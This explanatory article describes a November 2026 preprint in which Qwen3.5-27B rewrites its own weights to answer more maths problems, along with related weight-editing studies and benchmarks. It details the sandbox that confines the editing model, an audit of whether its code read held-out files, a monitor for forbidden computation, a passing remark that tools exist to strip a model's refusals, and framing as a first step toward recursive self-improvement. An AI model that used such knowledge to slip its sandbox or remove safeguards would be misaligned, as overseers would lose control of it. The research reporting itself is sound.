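# The open AI model that rewrote its own weights: what the November 2026 preprint shows

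## What was reported and how the experiment worked

In self-rewriting, a language model changes its own weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine how it answers. The model writes code that replaces some of those numbers, then runs itself with and without the change to see whether the change helped. Fan, He and colleagues (2026) introduced the term in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*. They gave the task to Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and change its weights. On 490 maths problems not used in the editing, the model answered 57.2% correctly before its most successful edit and 63.8% afterwards.

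Fan and colleagues published the work as a preprint in November 2026. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and papers, lists it under 16 November, and the paper itself is dated 18 November. The first and last of its eleven authors work at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and the co-authors' universities include Carnegie Mellon, Rutgers, Princeton and Stanford. All the experiments use one model family, Qwen3.5, in sizes of 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights (2B, 4B, 9B and 27B). Only the largest model improved itself, which is narrow evidence for a title about language models in general. The researchers also had the models try to repair deliberately damaged copies of themselves, and they end by asking that a person approve every new version a model makes of itself.

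Fan and colleagues open with Alan Turing's 1947 suggestion of "letting the machine alter its own instructions". The direct precedent is an experiment at MIT in which researchers used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to edit the weights of a far smaller Qwen model, as Franzen (2026) reported on 2 November 2026 in *'Like gene editing for neural networks'*. In the new experiment, no stronger model takes part, and the model that writes the edit starts with the same 27 billion weights as the model that receives it.

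### Weights, layers and hidden states

A language model handles text in tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. It uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, draws one, appends it and repeats the computation. The weights are the fixed numbers in that computation. They are the same for every user, and most are stored in large tables called matrices. A changed weight affects every later answer, including those in new conversations, where the earlier prompt no longer has any effect.

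The computation runs through a stack of layers, 64 in the 27B model. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the hidden state, and two blocks in each layer add to those numbers. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) block is a small network that processes each token separately. Each block ends in an output matrix, the table of weights through which it adds its result to the hidden state. After the last layer, an output layer turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token.

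A hidden state is thousands of numbers long, and a single one of them rarely means much alone. Researchers therefore look for directions, patterns across the whole list. Take the average hidden state over answers that finish, take the average over answers that never finish, and subtract one from the other. The result is a direction, and it captures roughly how the two kinds of answer differ inside the model. An edit can then weaken that direction in an output matrix $W$:

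$$W' = W - \alpha\, u u^{\top} W$$

Here $u$ is the direction, scaled to length one, and $\alpha$ is the fraction to remove. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, a block was about to add (3, 4), and $u$ was (1, 0). With $\alpha = 0.05$, the block would add (2.85, 4) instead. The component along $u$ shrinks by 5%, and the rest is unchanged.

Developers normally change weights by gradient training. They show the model examples of the output they want and measure how far off its own output is. They then use calculus to find, for every weight at once, the rate at which the error would change if that weight moved a little. The full set of these rates is the gradient. A program called the optimizer uses it to adjust the weights slightly, and the cycle repeats with new examples, usually a great many times. Gradient training needs memory for the gradients and the optimizer's records, on top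 of what it takes to run the model. Fan and colleagues emphasize the contrast with their own experiment, in which the sessions that produced the largest gains took a few hours each on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models.

Earlier work on self-improvement used an optimizer to change the weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues let a model write its own training data and directions for the update. They call this output a "self-edit", which is a bit confusing next to the new paper, because their system still changes the weights through fine-tuning, a further round of gradient training on that data. In self-rewriting, the model picks the weights to change and writes a formula for their new values.

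An edit is a set of replacement values for some of the weights. The model writes a few lines of code that compute those values from the old ones, rather than typing out millions of numbers. The edit behind the 6.6-point gain only adds 0.5 to one group of weights in 48 of the layers. When Fan and colleagues write that every value comes from the model's own reasoning, they mean that the model came up with the formula by reasoning, and the code then calculated the values.

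Qwen3.5 models reason at length before they answer, and the researchers cap reasoning and answer together at 16,384 tokens in the final evaluations and 4,096 in some of the sessions. If the model is still reasoning at the limit, its answer counts as wrong, even if the right result already appears in the reasoning. On the 490 problems, the unedited model got 57.2% of its answers right and ran out of tokens on 33.6%, so only about 9% were finished but wrong. Accuracy in this experiment therefore depends on both getting the maths right and finishing within the limit. Most of the room for improvement is in finishing, so a model could gain many points without learning any maths.

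### A session from the first message to the last

The model edits its weights during a session, a single bounded conversation with a program that carries out its requests. The researchers call this program the framework. In the opening message, they tell the model that the weights it will edit are its own, that it should get better at competition mathematics by changing them directly, and that it will receive no training.

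Fan and colleagues also advise the model to look at its wrong and unfinished answers first, find the components behind the failure, try a change at several strengths, and keep an edit only if it helps on problems that were not used to choose it. They supply four small helper functions, including one that implements the formula for weakening a direction and one that computes the difference between the averages of two groups. No person steers the session once it has begun, and the model chooses which answers to compare, which layers to change and by how much. But Fan and colleagues give it the outline of a sensible investigation, which qualifies their phrase "by its own reasoning".

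The message also sets a more specific goal than "get better". The model must clearly reduce the number of answers lost to the failure it sees at the start, without significantly lowering accuracy, and must make no edit if it cannot do both. It may not simply make itself stop thinking early regardless of the problem.

The model first receives a starting diagnosis. The unedited model answers 256 practice problems once each, and the framework grades the answers and reports the accuracy, how many answers ran out of tokens, how many of those ended in repetition, and how often the finished answers were right. To detect repetition, the framework compresses the last 6,000 characters of each unfinished answer. Repetitive text compresses well, so the answer counts as a loop if those characters shrink to under 15% of their original size. The model can also open a file with every graded answer and follow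 its reasoning.

From then on the session proceeds in turns. In each turn the model writes a few sentences on what the last result showed and what comes next, then takes exactly one action.

| Action | What happens | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Run code | Python code reads weights, computes statistics, and saves or deletes an edit | 200 code runs, each up to ten minutes |
| Answer problems | The unedited model, the edited model or both answer practice problems that the model picks | Counts as one of 20 runs of the model |
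| Read hidden states | The weights process up to 256 texts and return hidden states from chosen layers | Counts as one of the same 20 runs |

A run of the model is a single request, which under the earlier rules can produce up to 512 answers, or 256 with the edit and 256 without it. Twenty runs therefore allow a good deal of testing if there is time, but often there was not. In one session at the 16,384-token limit, each run that answered problems took about half an hour, and the researchers eventually stopped the session. Because runs were so slow at that limit, they gave the 27B model's other sessions on its own weights a limit of 4,096 tokens.

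A session can become too long for the model to use effectively. When the conversation passes 90,000 tokens, the framework starts a new one containing the task, a log of the runs so far and the contents of the model's notes file. The edit is saved on disk, so the restart doesn't erase it.

Throughout the session, the model reasons with its unedited weights. An edit applies only to the test runs that the model requests, which it can do as often as the budget allows, and the framework reloads the original weights before each of the model's replies. A disastrous edit can therefore produce garbage in a test, but it can't affect the model's reasoning. "Rewriting itself" is a slightly generous description, because the model doing the editing keeps its original weights. The improved model also doesn't carry out the next improvement, since each session that Fan and colleagues report starts from the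 published weights of the base model.

### What the model may not do

The framework's code enforces the ban on training. It turns off gradients in the Python environment and rejects any code that computes them or calls an optimizer. It also rejects code that loads a model, starts another process or uses the network, and the environment has no GPU. Without these restrictions, the model could have run itself privately, outside its 20 runs, or gotten outside help.

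Other bans concern the edit. The model may replace any table of weights with another of the same shape, except the table that turns tokens into their first hidden states, the final normalisation (a rescaling step after the last layer) and the output layer. It also may not multiply a whole table by one constant. Fan and colleagues wanted to rule out edits that amount to changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choice of tokens is, because anyone who runs a model can change that without editing anything. Their tests use a temperature of 0.6 throughout.

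In the early sessions, these defences did not stop the model's code from reading other files on the machine, which could have included the held-out problems. Fan and colleagues later checked all 573 code runs from the nine sessions they analysed under those rules, by scanning the code and reading every turn. No run had opened a weight file or a held-out problem. For the later sessions, they restricted the code to its own folder and the framework's functions.

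A session ends when the model has used its 20 runs, when time runs out (two and a half to three and a half hours, depending on the session), or after 160 turns, a cap the researchers don't tell the model about. The model then writes a final reply with its edit and the evidence for it. It can withdraw by deleting the edit.

Fan and colleagues used two protocols for this last step. In the first, the model alone decides whether to submit its edit. In the second, the framework first tests the edit once on reserved practice problems that the session cannot access, and the model sees the result before it submits or withdraws the edit. The 63.8% comes from the second protocol.

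### Accuracy and the paired test

Fan and colleagues define accuracy as an average over everything the model might be asked and everything it might reply:

$$\mathrm{Acc}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\,[\,g(x,y)\,]$$

The model with weights $\theta$ writes an answer $y$ to a randomly drawn problem $x$ and receives a score $g$. The score is 1 if the reasoning ended within the token limit and the final answer matches the reference answer, and 0 otherwise. A program compares the two answers, so no person or model judges the quality of the reasoning. A test can only estimate the model's average score from a limited number of answers, and the same model will score somewhat differently each time because it draws its tokens at random.

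That noise is a real problem for a model that wants to know whether a small edit helped, and the paired test is the answer to it. The unedited and the edited model answer the same problems with the same random seeds, a seed being the number that fixes a sequence of random draws. Hard problems are then equally hard for both sides. For each of $m$ problems, with $n$ answers from each model, the test computes the change in the share of correct answers, $d_i$. It then takes the mean of these changes, $\hat\delta$, and a standard error, which indicates how far the mean could be off by chance:

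$$d_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(g^{1}_{ij} - g^{0}_{ij}\right), \qquad \hat\delta = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE}(\hat\delta) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(d_i - \hat\delta\right)^2}$$

The superscript 1 marks the edited model and 0 the unedited one. A toy example with four problems and two answers per problem shows the result.

| Problem | Correct without the edit | Correct with the edit | Change $d_i$ |
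|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 |
| B | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0 |
| C | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 |

The mean change is 0.25, so the edited model looks 25 points better. Each $d_i$ lies 0.25 from the mean, so the squared deviations add up to 0.25, and dividing by 4 × 3 = 12 gives about 0.021. The standard error is the square root of that, about 0.14. A 95% interval extends roughly two standard errors to either side of the mean, from about −0.03 to 0.53. It includes zero, so the apparent gain is compatible with an edit that does nothing. If 40 problems showed the same pattern, half with a change of 0.5 and half with none, the standard error would fall to 0.04 and the interval would run from about 0.17 to 0.33. That interval excludes zero, so the same 25-point gain would be believable.

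The model gets the mean and its standard error, the change in the share of answers that ran out of tokens, the number of answers that went from wrong to right, and the number that went from right to wrong.

Fan and colleagues found that two runs of the same weights with the same seed begin alike and then drift apart, because the software does not reproduce its output exactly. Even an unedited model run twice would therefore get some problems wrong the first time and right the second. Several of the paper's figures show answers side by side, but a single corrected answer, however striking, proves nothing about an edit. Judging an edit requires comparing how many answers become right with how many become wrong over many problems.

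### The problems and the final evaluation

All the maths problems come from DeepScaleR, a public collection. The researchers removed every problem that overlaps with seven well-known test sets, including MATH-500, two years of the American AIME competition and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They kept 3,000 of the remaining problems for practice. The model may use these and their reference answers freely during a session, except for the 300 that the second protocol reserves. Another 1,000 problems are held out of every session.

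For the main evaluation, Fan and colleagues took the second half of the held-out set, 500 problems that no earlier run of any kind had used, and dropped 10 that repeated another problem word for word, leaving 490. Before running the evaluation, they wrote the analysis code and recorded the question, the problems, the number of answers, the statistical test and the threshold for success. Researchers do this so that they cannot choose, even unintentionally, an analysis that makes the result look better. Each model answered each problem eight times at the 16,384-token limit, for a total of 3,920 answers per model.

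The researchers tested how often chance alone would produce a gain at least as large as the one observed. If an edit had no effect, a problem's change $d_i$ would be as likely to be negative as positive. So the program randomly keeps or flips the sign of each change, recomputes the mean, and repeats this 100,000 times. The p-value is the share of these means that are at least as large as the real one, and the researchers call an edit significantly better only if the p-value is below 0.05. In the toy case above, only two problems have a nonzero change, and random flips leave both positive a quarter of the time, so the p-value is 0.25, far above the threshold. The test counts each problem, rather than each answer, as one piece of evidence because the eight answers to a problem tend to succeed or fail together. Counting them separately would make the result look more certain than it is.

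The experiment is carefully designed, more so than the abstract's excited tone suggests. Eight of the 490 problems were reworded practice problems, but removing them doesn't change the direction or significance of any comparison. Qwen3.5's original training data may also have included some of the problems, since the collection is public. That hardly affects the comparison, because the edited and unedited models share that training.

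The researchers designed the evaluation for an edit from the first protocol, then reused it for the edits from the second, with the same 490 problems and the same 3,920 answers from the base model. If the base model happened to score a little low in that one sample, every edit looks a little better than it should. The effect can't be large, because with this many answers the standard error from sampling them is at most about 0.8 points.

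It is harder to say how far the result extends beyond these problems, because the practice and held-out problems come from the same pool and the evaluation therefore tests the edits only on new problems of a familiar kind. The opening message tells the model to expect science problems as well, but the 490 problems are all maths. The token limit, however, makes the evaluation a harder test of the edits than it had to be. The sessions that produced the submitted edits of the 27B model's own weights had a limit of 4,096 tokens, which cut off most answers, and the evaluation allows four times as many. An edit that merely helped the model fit its answers within the shorter limit would have helped much less at the longer one.

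## The MIT experiment in which a stronger model edited a weaker one

About two weeks before the Illinois preprint appeared, four MIT researchers published *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about a model that repaired another model by changing its weights. They asked GPT-6 Astra to work out what a neural network did, fix one that failed, or write a new one from scratch, all without gradient training. They call this weight-space programming. In their best-known result, they asked Astra to improve the maths ability of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small relative of the Illinois models with about 3% as many weights as the 27B model.

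### How Astra weakened the reasoning loops

When Qwen3.5-0.8B reasons at length, it often gets stuck rechecking a result in the same words until it runs out of tokens. Its developers warn of such loops in the model card, the document that accompanies a published model. The MIT researchers tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, with a limit of 32,768 tokens. This was twice the limit in the Illinois evaluation, but 93% of the answers still reached it.

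Astra had a Python session with access to the weights, a supply of practice problems, and a budget of 50 runs of the small model, each of which could cover hundreds of problems. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, an analysis by ZhiW and three colleagues at UC San Diego (2026), reports that the instructions mentioned looping as a possible issue but not how to fix it. The MIT post's claim that Astra identified the problem is therefore true only of its location in the weights, since the researchers had already hinted at looping.

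Astra read some of the small model's answers and confirmed that looping was the main failure. It then wrote pairs of short texts, one with repetition and one without. Goedecke (2026) recounts in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that four pairs were enough. Astra used the small model's hidden states on the two kinds of text to find a direction associated with repetition. It measured which weights contributed most to that direction, reduced them and tested the result. ZhiW's group found that a direction computed from the small model's real answers works substantially less well than one computed from the invented texts.

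The final edit changes the MLP blocks in layers 15 and 19, the locations that TabbyML's *Weight-Space Playground* marks on a diagram of the model. An MLP block contains many small units called neurons. Each neuron's activity varies from token to token, and its column in the output matrix determines what it adds to the hidden state when it is active. Astra subtracted the repetition direction from the columns of 64 neurons in each block. Each column has 1,024 weights, one for each number in the hidden state, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, or 0.016% of the total.

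Let $u$ be the repetition direction, $a_j$ the activity of neuron $j$ on the current token, and $c_j$ the amount of $u$ that the edit takes out of that neuron's column. The output of the block then changes by

$$\Delta h = -\Big(\sum_j c_j\, a_j\Big)\, u$$

The change always lies along $u$, and its size depends on how active the chosen neurons are. If they are inactive on a token, the edit has no effect there. ZhiW therefore classes the edit as a special case of activation steering, an older technique in which researchers shift a model's hidden states along a direction while the model runs. The simplest form adds the same amount at every token.

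Franzen gives the results from the MIT team's documentation:

| Measure | Unedited model | Edited model |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 accuracy | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| GSM8K accuracy (school word problems) | 13.8% | 67.1% |
| IFEval accuracy (following explicit instructions) | 21.0% | 62.3% |
| MATH-500 answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% | 33.1% |

The request was for better maths, but instruction following also improved threefold, which makes sense if loops spoil other answers too. On MATH-500, the share of answers that stopped before the limit rose by 60 points and accuracy rose by 40, so the extra finished answers could account for the whole gain.

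The MIT researchers themselves say that the edit adds no mathematical ability, as Maier (2026) points out in *Weight-Space Programming*. They also ran a sensible check by giving Astra the same task on Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops. Gemma's score rose only from 6.8% to 7.7% at best.

The result is solid. The MIT team released every prompt, reply and piece of code, and an engineer at Hugging Face rebuilt the edited model from those logs and repeated the evaluation. How reliably Astra could find such an edit again is less clear. The successful attempt took 158 turns, 80 Python runs and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours of waiting for a service to come back. Takehi and colleagues made one attempt at each budget, and more testing didn't always help. With 25 runs of the small model instead of 50, Astra's edit reached only 14.1% on MATH-500, and it scored 39.9% on IFEval, compared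 with 49.0% with 10 runs.

### Two cheaper ways to get a similar gain

The starting score of 7.9% was so low partly because the researchers had switched on the small model's long reasoning, which Qwen leaves off by default. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) describes an independent re-run in which the unedited model, with long reasoning off, scored 44% to 52% on MATH-500 at the same token limit. Astra's 20-hour search thus raised the score with long reasoning on to roughly what anyone can get by turning it off. The sixfold improvement is real under the MIT settings, but it is a poor guide to how much a user would gain.

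Gradient training can also stop the loops. In *A Bias in Disguise*, Syed (2026) trained Qwen3.5-0.8B on its own correct answers to other maths problems, changing only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them. Training took two to nine minutes on one GPU and raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5% at a limit of 4,096 tokens. Fifty training examples were enough. The choice of weights mattered, since training 1,398 weights at random positions gave only 16.3%.

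At each of the first three layers, the optimizer concentrated its changes on the one position in the hidden state that varies least from token to token. Changing the weights that act on a nearly constant number has nearly the same effect at every token, so the edit amounts to adding a fixed vector to the hidden state. Syed confirmed this by adding three such vectors to the unedited model, which then did as well as the edited one.

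Which edit is better depends on the token limit. At 32,768 tokens, Syed measured 52.1% for Astra's edit and about 45.6% for the trained edits at full strength. The trained edits scored higher at every limit up to 16,384, with 39.5% against 6.7% for Astra's edit at 4,096. Combining Astra's edit with a half-strength trained edit gave 62.2% at the longest limit, ten points more than Astra's edit alone, and used half as many tokens.

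A few minutes of ordinary training achieved most of the same gain, so this comparison doesn't support the MIT prediction that models reasoning about weights will soon replace optimizers. But the combined score means Astra had found something this training missed.

### Reading small networks and writing new ones

Astra also worked on networks without using any code. The MIT researchers pasted the weights into the prompt as text, and Astra named the right game for four game-playing networks and the right shape for three image generators. It also repaired a network that controlled a simulated car. The car never got over a ramp in 256 attempts before the repair, and it succeeded in all 1,024 attempts afterwards.

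Naming the game is easier than it sounds because the inputs carried labels such as "agent" and "moving objects", and Goedecke needed only three lines of Python to plot which squares of the board each network weighted most heavily. If the agent's squares form a row along the bottom, the game is probably Breakout. Weaker models can do this too. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, got correct answers for Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout from an open-weight model on a laptop, after about an hour of computation for each.

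For three simple arcade games, Astra wrote networks from scratch in a single reply, without running them. The MIT team compared them with networks it had trained for 500 million steps by PPO (proximal policy optimization), a standard method of learning by trial and error. In Breakout, Astra's network scored 517 points and the PPO network scored 25. Astra's networks scored slightly lower than the PPO networks in Asterix (53.2 against 55.2) and much lower in Seaquest (53.1 against 88.9). Astra also wrote a network for Go on a 9×9 board. Against a trained network of the same size, Astra's network won 70% to 79% of the games when Astra could run it 50 times while writing it, and 26% to 43% when Astra couldn't run it at all.

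Astra wrote these networks by first devising a strategy, such as working out where the ball will land and moving the paddle there, and then translating it into weights. As Maier observes, this is a real skill, but a different one from understanding weights produced by training. The MIT team didn't make the obvious comparison with an ordinary program that uses the same strategy.

The Qwen result therefore doesn't prove that Astra can find what is wrong with a language model just by reading its weights. In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, Honnibal (2026) reports that Astra read raw weights without tools only in small networks, of up to 172,000 weights. Every experiment on a language model involved Python, and the Qwen repair also involved running the model. Astra tried four times to pick out a language model that flatters its users from the weights alone, and failed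 each time.

### Older ways to change a model's weights

Researchers were changing individual weights long before either experiment. ROME (2022) and its successor MEMIT, both by Kevin Meng and colleagues, replace facts in a language model, for example so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME treats an MLP's output matrix as a kind of lookup table. The activity of the neurons when the model reads "Eiffel Tower" is a key $k$, and the vector that the matrix returns for it is a value. The method first finds a value $v$ that leads the model to the new answer, and then changes the matrix so that $k$ retrieves $v$. In simplified form, the update is

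$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k^{\top}k}$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$, and any input at right angles to $k$ gives the same output as before. The full version of ROME adds a correction that protects other stored facts, and MEMIT spreads thousands of new facts over several layers. Both methods find $v$ by following a gradient. People designed the formula and chose where to apply it.

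SEAL, the self-adapting system of Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, hands more of the decision to the model, but gradient training still makes the change.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which sets a stricter condition for self-modification. It is a program that contains a formal description of its own code, hardware and goal. It searches for a proof that rewriting its code in some way would serve the goal better than leaving the code alone and searching further, and it makes the rewrite only if it finds one. If the description is accurate, no rewrite can be a mistake by the machine's own standard.

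Astra and the Illinois model both try each edit on a sample of problems and keep it if the score goes up, without proving anything about the edit. Testing is far more practical than proof, because it is hard even to state formally what "better at maths" means for a network with billions of weights. However, an edit can raise the score on the sample without improving the model's results on other problems.

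| Approach | Who chooses the change | How the new weights arise | Whose weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME and MEMIT | Researchers | A fixed formula, after a gradient search for the target value | Any suitable language model's |
| SEAL | The model, by writing training data | Gradient training | The model's own |
| Gödel machine (a theoretical design) | The program | Any rewrite with a proof of benefit | The program's own code |
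| Weight-space programming | GPT-6 Astra | Code that Astra writes | A much smaller model's |
| Self-rewriting | Qwen3.5-27B | Code that the model writes | Its own |

The procedure Astra followed on Qwen was already known. Goedecke would have tried the same steps, and existing tools use a similar method to remove a model's tendency to refuse requests. The new part was that a general-purpose model carried out the whole investigation, choosing the comparison, the layers and the strength of the change. Honnibal, one of the sceptics, thinks models from a year or two earlier would have failed at all of these tasks.

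### Whether the Illinois model was the first

Fan and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, no language model had previously improved itself by rewriting its own weights through its own reasoning, without gradients or training. None of the approaches above meets every condition, so the claim holds against them. SEAL fails only the condition about gradients, and Astra fails only the condition that the weights be the model's own. Fan and colleagues also acknowledge that the MIT work lists a model editing its own weights as a next step.

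That step was technically small. The helper functions in the Illinois sessions already include the main tools for a repair like Astra's, and the opening message outlines the investigation, although Astra had to put its method together with less help. It also matters little technically that the editor and the edited model are the same, because the editor works with its original weights throughout. An equally capable model from another company could have done the editing.

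The more important change is that the two models are equally strong. When a strong model improves a weak one, the result can still be far worse than the editor, so the editor is still the best model anyone has. A model that improves one as capable as itself has made something better than itself. Recursive self-improvement, in which each improved system makes the next improvement, couldn't begin without that step. The Illinois result is one example of it, on one type of problem.

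### Tests of other models and other tasks

Two further studies from November 2026 tested weight editing more systematically, and at first sight they contradict each other. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) conclude that current models cannot yet patch language models. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) got edits as accurate as gradient training.

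WeightBench is a set of 42 tasks in five groups, on networks with between 2,000 and 7 billion weights. Marasini and colleagues wanted to know whether models can reason about weights or merely stumble on good edits by trial and error. They therefore limited the testing severely. The editor works in a closed environment without the usual software for running models, some tasks forbid running the network at all, and a monitor watches for attempts to calculate the network's output by hand. Each task receives a score between 0 and 1:

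$$S = S^{+}\, e^{-2.23\,D}\,(1 - 0.1\,e)\,(1 - 0.1\,r)$$

$S^{+}$ is success at the task itself, which for a repair is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieves. $D$ is the loss in other abilities, $e$ reflects the size of the edit, and $r$ is the share of the testing budget that the editor used. If an edit achieves half of the possible improvement, reduces other abilities by 10%, has the largest permitted size, and uses the whole testing budget, it scores 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.32.

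| Group of tasks | Number of tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working out what a network does | 10 | 0.744 | 0.928 |
| Repairing a network | 13 | 0.404 | 0.571 (9 tasks) |
| Recognising impossible edits | 5 | 0.492 | 0.260 |
| Writing a network from scratch | 6 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Compressing a network without data | 8 | 0.207 | 0.220 |

Both models did well at reading and writing networks, which fits the MIT findings. No editor repaired language models nearly as well as a solution that Marasini and colleagues fitted with gradients.

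The evidence on repairs is incomplete, though. Marasini and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra, and they left out the four reasoning-loop tasks for GPT-6.1 Sol because each takes more than an hour of GPU time. Those four are the closest match to the MIT repair. They also gave a 0 to every run their monitor flagged, pending a human review that hasn't happened yet. That affected 11 of the 77 runs by Claude Opus 5.5, so the true scores may be higher.

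Skianis and Likas allowed much more testing and set easier tasks. They used Qwen2.5-0.5B, an older and even smaller model, and six word or number tasks, such as giving the opposite of a word, translating it into French or doubling a number. The unedited model gets almost none of these right without an explanation of the task, but it gets 89.3% right with 16 worked examples in the prompt. Learning a task from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change the weights. The editors, four leading models, had to reproduce the effect of those 16 examples by changing the weights, so that the small model could do the task with nothing extra in its prompt. The editors could run the model 50 times, with up to 64 texts each time.

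| Method | Average accuracy on new items |
|---|---|
| No edit and no examples | 0.3% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3% |
| Edit by GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% |
| Edit by Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5% |
| Edits by a fixed script | 56% to 59% |
| Gradient training, four versions | 86.5% to 88.2% |

The differences between the editors and gradient training are small enough to be due to chance. The scripts, which inserted the same kind of direction that the editors often used, did well on opposites and capital cities but scored close to zero on arithmetic, where the editors adapted their approach. So the editors' reasoning contributed something a fixed formula couldn't.

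The editors matched gradient training, but they already knew the opposite of "hot" and wrote extra examples of their own. When Skianis and Likas restricted them to the 16 examples, Astra fell to 81.0%, clearly below gradient training. The edits were also fragile. When a test phrased the task as a question, accuracy with the Fable edits dropped to 13%, while putting the examples in the prompt still gave 89%. Many of the edits included a detector for the exact prompt format, and a different format didn't trigger it.

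The two studies are compatible because they allowed different amounts of testing. Astra's repair of Qwen, the word-task edits and the Illinois sessions all relied on trying out changes, with up to 20 runs of the model in the Illinois sessions. WeightBench permits far less testing, and there the repairs of language models mostly fell short. Today's models seem fairly good at guessing which weights to change, but they are much worse at knowing whether the guess is right without a test.

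The successful edits of language models also relied on skills the models already had, which is easier than teaching new ones. Qwen3.5-0.8B could already solve about half of MATH-500 with long reasoning turned off, and Qwen2.5-0.5B could do the word tasks once it had seen examples. The 27B model in Illinois likewise lost most of its points to answers that never finished. Marasini and colleagues included both repairs that unblock an existing skill and requests for knowledge the model never had in WeightBench. The three Claude models did no better than chance at telling the two apart.

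The experiment by Skianis and Likas includes a partial exception. In a version without worked answers, Gemini 4 Argon wrote circuits for two arithmetic tasks into the small model, and they gave the right result for every new number. Each circuit took about ten million weights. One of them raised the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, to more than 750,000, so the model was useless for everything else.

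## The first two sessions and a small gain

Fan and colleagues completed two sessions under the first protocol, in which the 27B model edits its own weights and alone decides whether to submit the edit. The model withdrew its edit in the first session. In the second, it submitted one that raised accuracy on the 490 held-out problems by 1.1 points.

### A loop and a withdrawn edit

The first session used the full limit of 16,384 tokens per answer. In the starting diagnosis, the model got 61.7% of 256 practice problems right and ran out of tokens on 35.2%. Nearly all of the finished answers were correct, so the model concluded that the unfinished ones were lowering its accuracy. It then read some of them. In one, it had already found the answer, 6, but it kept repeating the same four sentences, saying it would write the answer down, until it hit the limit.

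The model requested its hidden states on this answer and on one that had finished. It compared the states at every pair of the last hundred positions, and in the looping answer the most similar pairs were 32 tokens apart in every layer it had read. Fan and colleagues confirmed the pattern with their own analysis and found no such period in the finished answer. The work is neat, but it describes the loop without explaining it, because if a text repeats every 32 tokens, its hidden states will nearly repeat every 32 tokens whatever caused the repetition.

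Next, the model took the difference between the looping and the finished states as its direction. It removed half of that direction from ten matrices, the two output matrices in each of layers 16, 24, 32, 40 and 48. The edited model solved more than the unedited one on ten looping problems that the model had picked, but the difference was close to zero on a broader set of thirty. A stronger edit of fourteen matrices gave the same pattern, so the model went back to the ten-matrix version and decided to withdraw it.

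The broader test mattered because the ten looping problems would make any edit look better than it was. The unedited model had already failed them, so it had few correct answers to lose. Each problem also keeps the same random seed throughout a session, so the unedited model tends to repeat the same loop, while almost any change to the weights makes the model write different text. Even a useless edit can therefore turn a few wrong answers into correct ones.

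The withdrawal never took effect. The model's last message contained the code to delete the edit, but in this session the framework did not run code in the last message. The ten edited matrices stayed on disk, and under the instructions, whatever was saved at the end would count as submitted. Fan and colleagues list the session as withdrawn because they go by the decision the model stated, which is a fair reading of the message.

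### A 5% change in layer 8

The first session ran out of time after 32 turns, with only seven of its 20 runs used, five of them for paired tests. Tests were faster in the second session, which had a limit of 4,096 tokens, and the model used all 20 runs, 15 of them for paired tests.

The lower token limit also changed the problem the model had to fix. In the new starting diagnosis, 80.5% of the answers ran out of tokens, and 96% of those that finished were right. None of the unfinished answers ended in a loop. The model wrote that "my reasoning is sound but I'm too verbose" and looked for the cause in its weights. But with four times as many tokens, only 35.2% of its answers to the same 256 problems had run out, so the lower limit caused more than half of these failures.

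The model first edited layer 56, where its hidden states differed clearly between finished and unfinished answers. The edit helped in the first small test but not in the next. Editing layer 48 worked no better, and neither did strengthening the direction instead of weakening it. None of these edits helped in any test on more than ten problems, and in one test an edit gained one answer and lost six.

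After eight runs, the model guessed that the verbosity might begin early in the network. It read layers 0 to 32 and found that the difference between the two kinds of answers was small at first and grew with depth. It then tried layer 8, a strange choice because the measurement suggested a deeper layer. Layer 8 was a hunch, and the evidence for it comes from the tests that followed.

For the final edit, the model averaged its layer-8 hidden states over 20 finished answers and over 20 unfinished ones. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length one:

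$$u = \frac{\bar h_{\text{unfinished}} - \bar h_{\text{finished}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{unfinished}} - \bar h_{\text{finished}} \rVert}$$

In the first session the model had used one answer of each kind, so its direction also contained every accidental difference between the two, such as the topics of the problems. Averaging over 20 answers cancels much of that, but not the effect of difficulty, since harder problems take longer and are more likely to end up in the unfinished group. *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with GPT-6 Astra as the editor. The instructions to Astra warned that correct answers come from easier and shorter problems, so a component that is more active on them needn't be the cause of success.

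The model then used the formula for weakening a direction, $W' = W - \alpha\,uu^{\top}W$, to remove 5% of this direction from the two output matrices of layer 8. If $u$ were (1, 0), a block output of (2, 3) would become (1.9, 3). Removing half, as in the first session, would give (1, 3).

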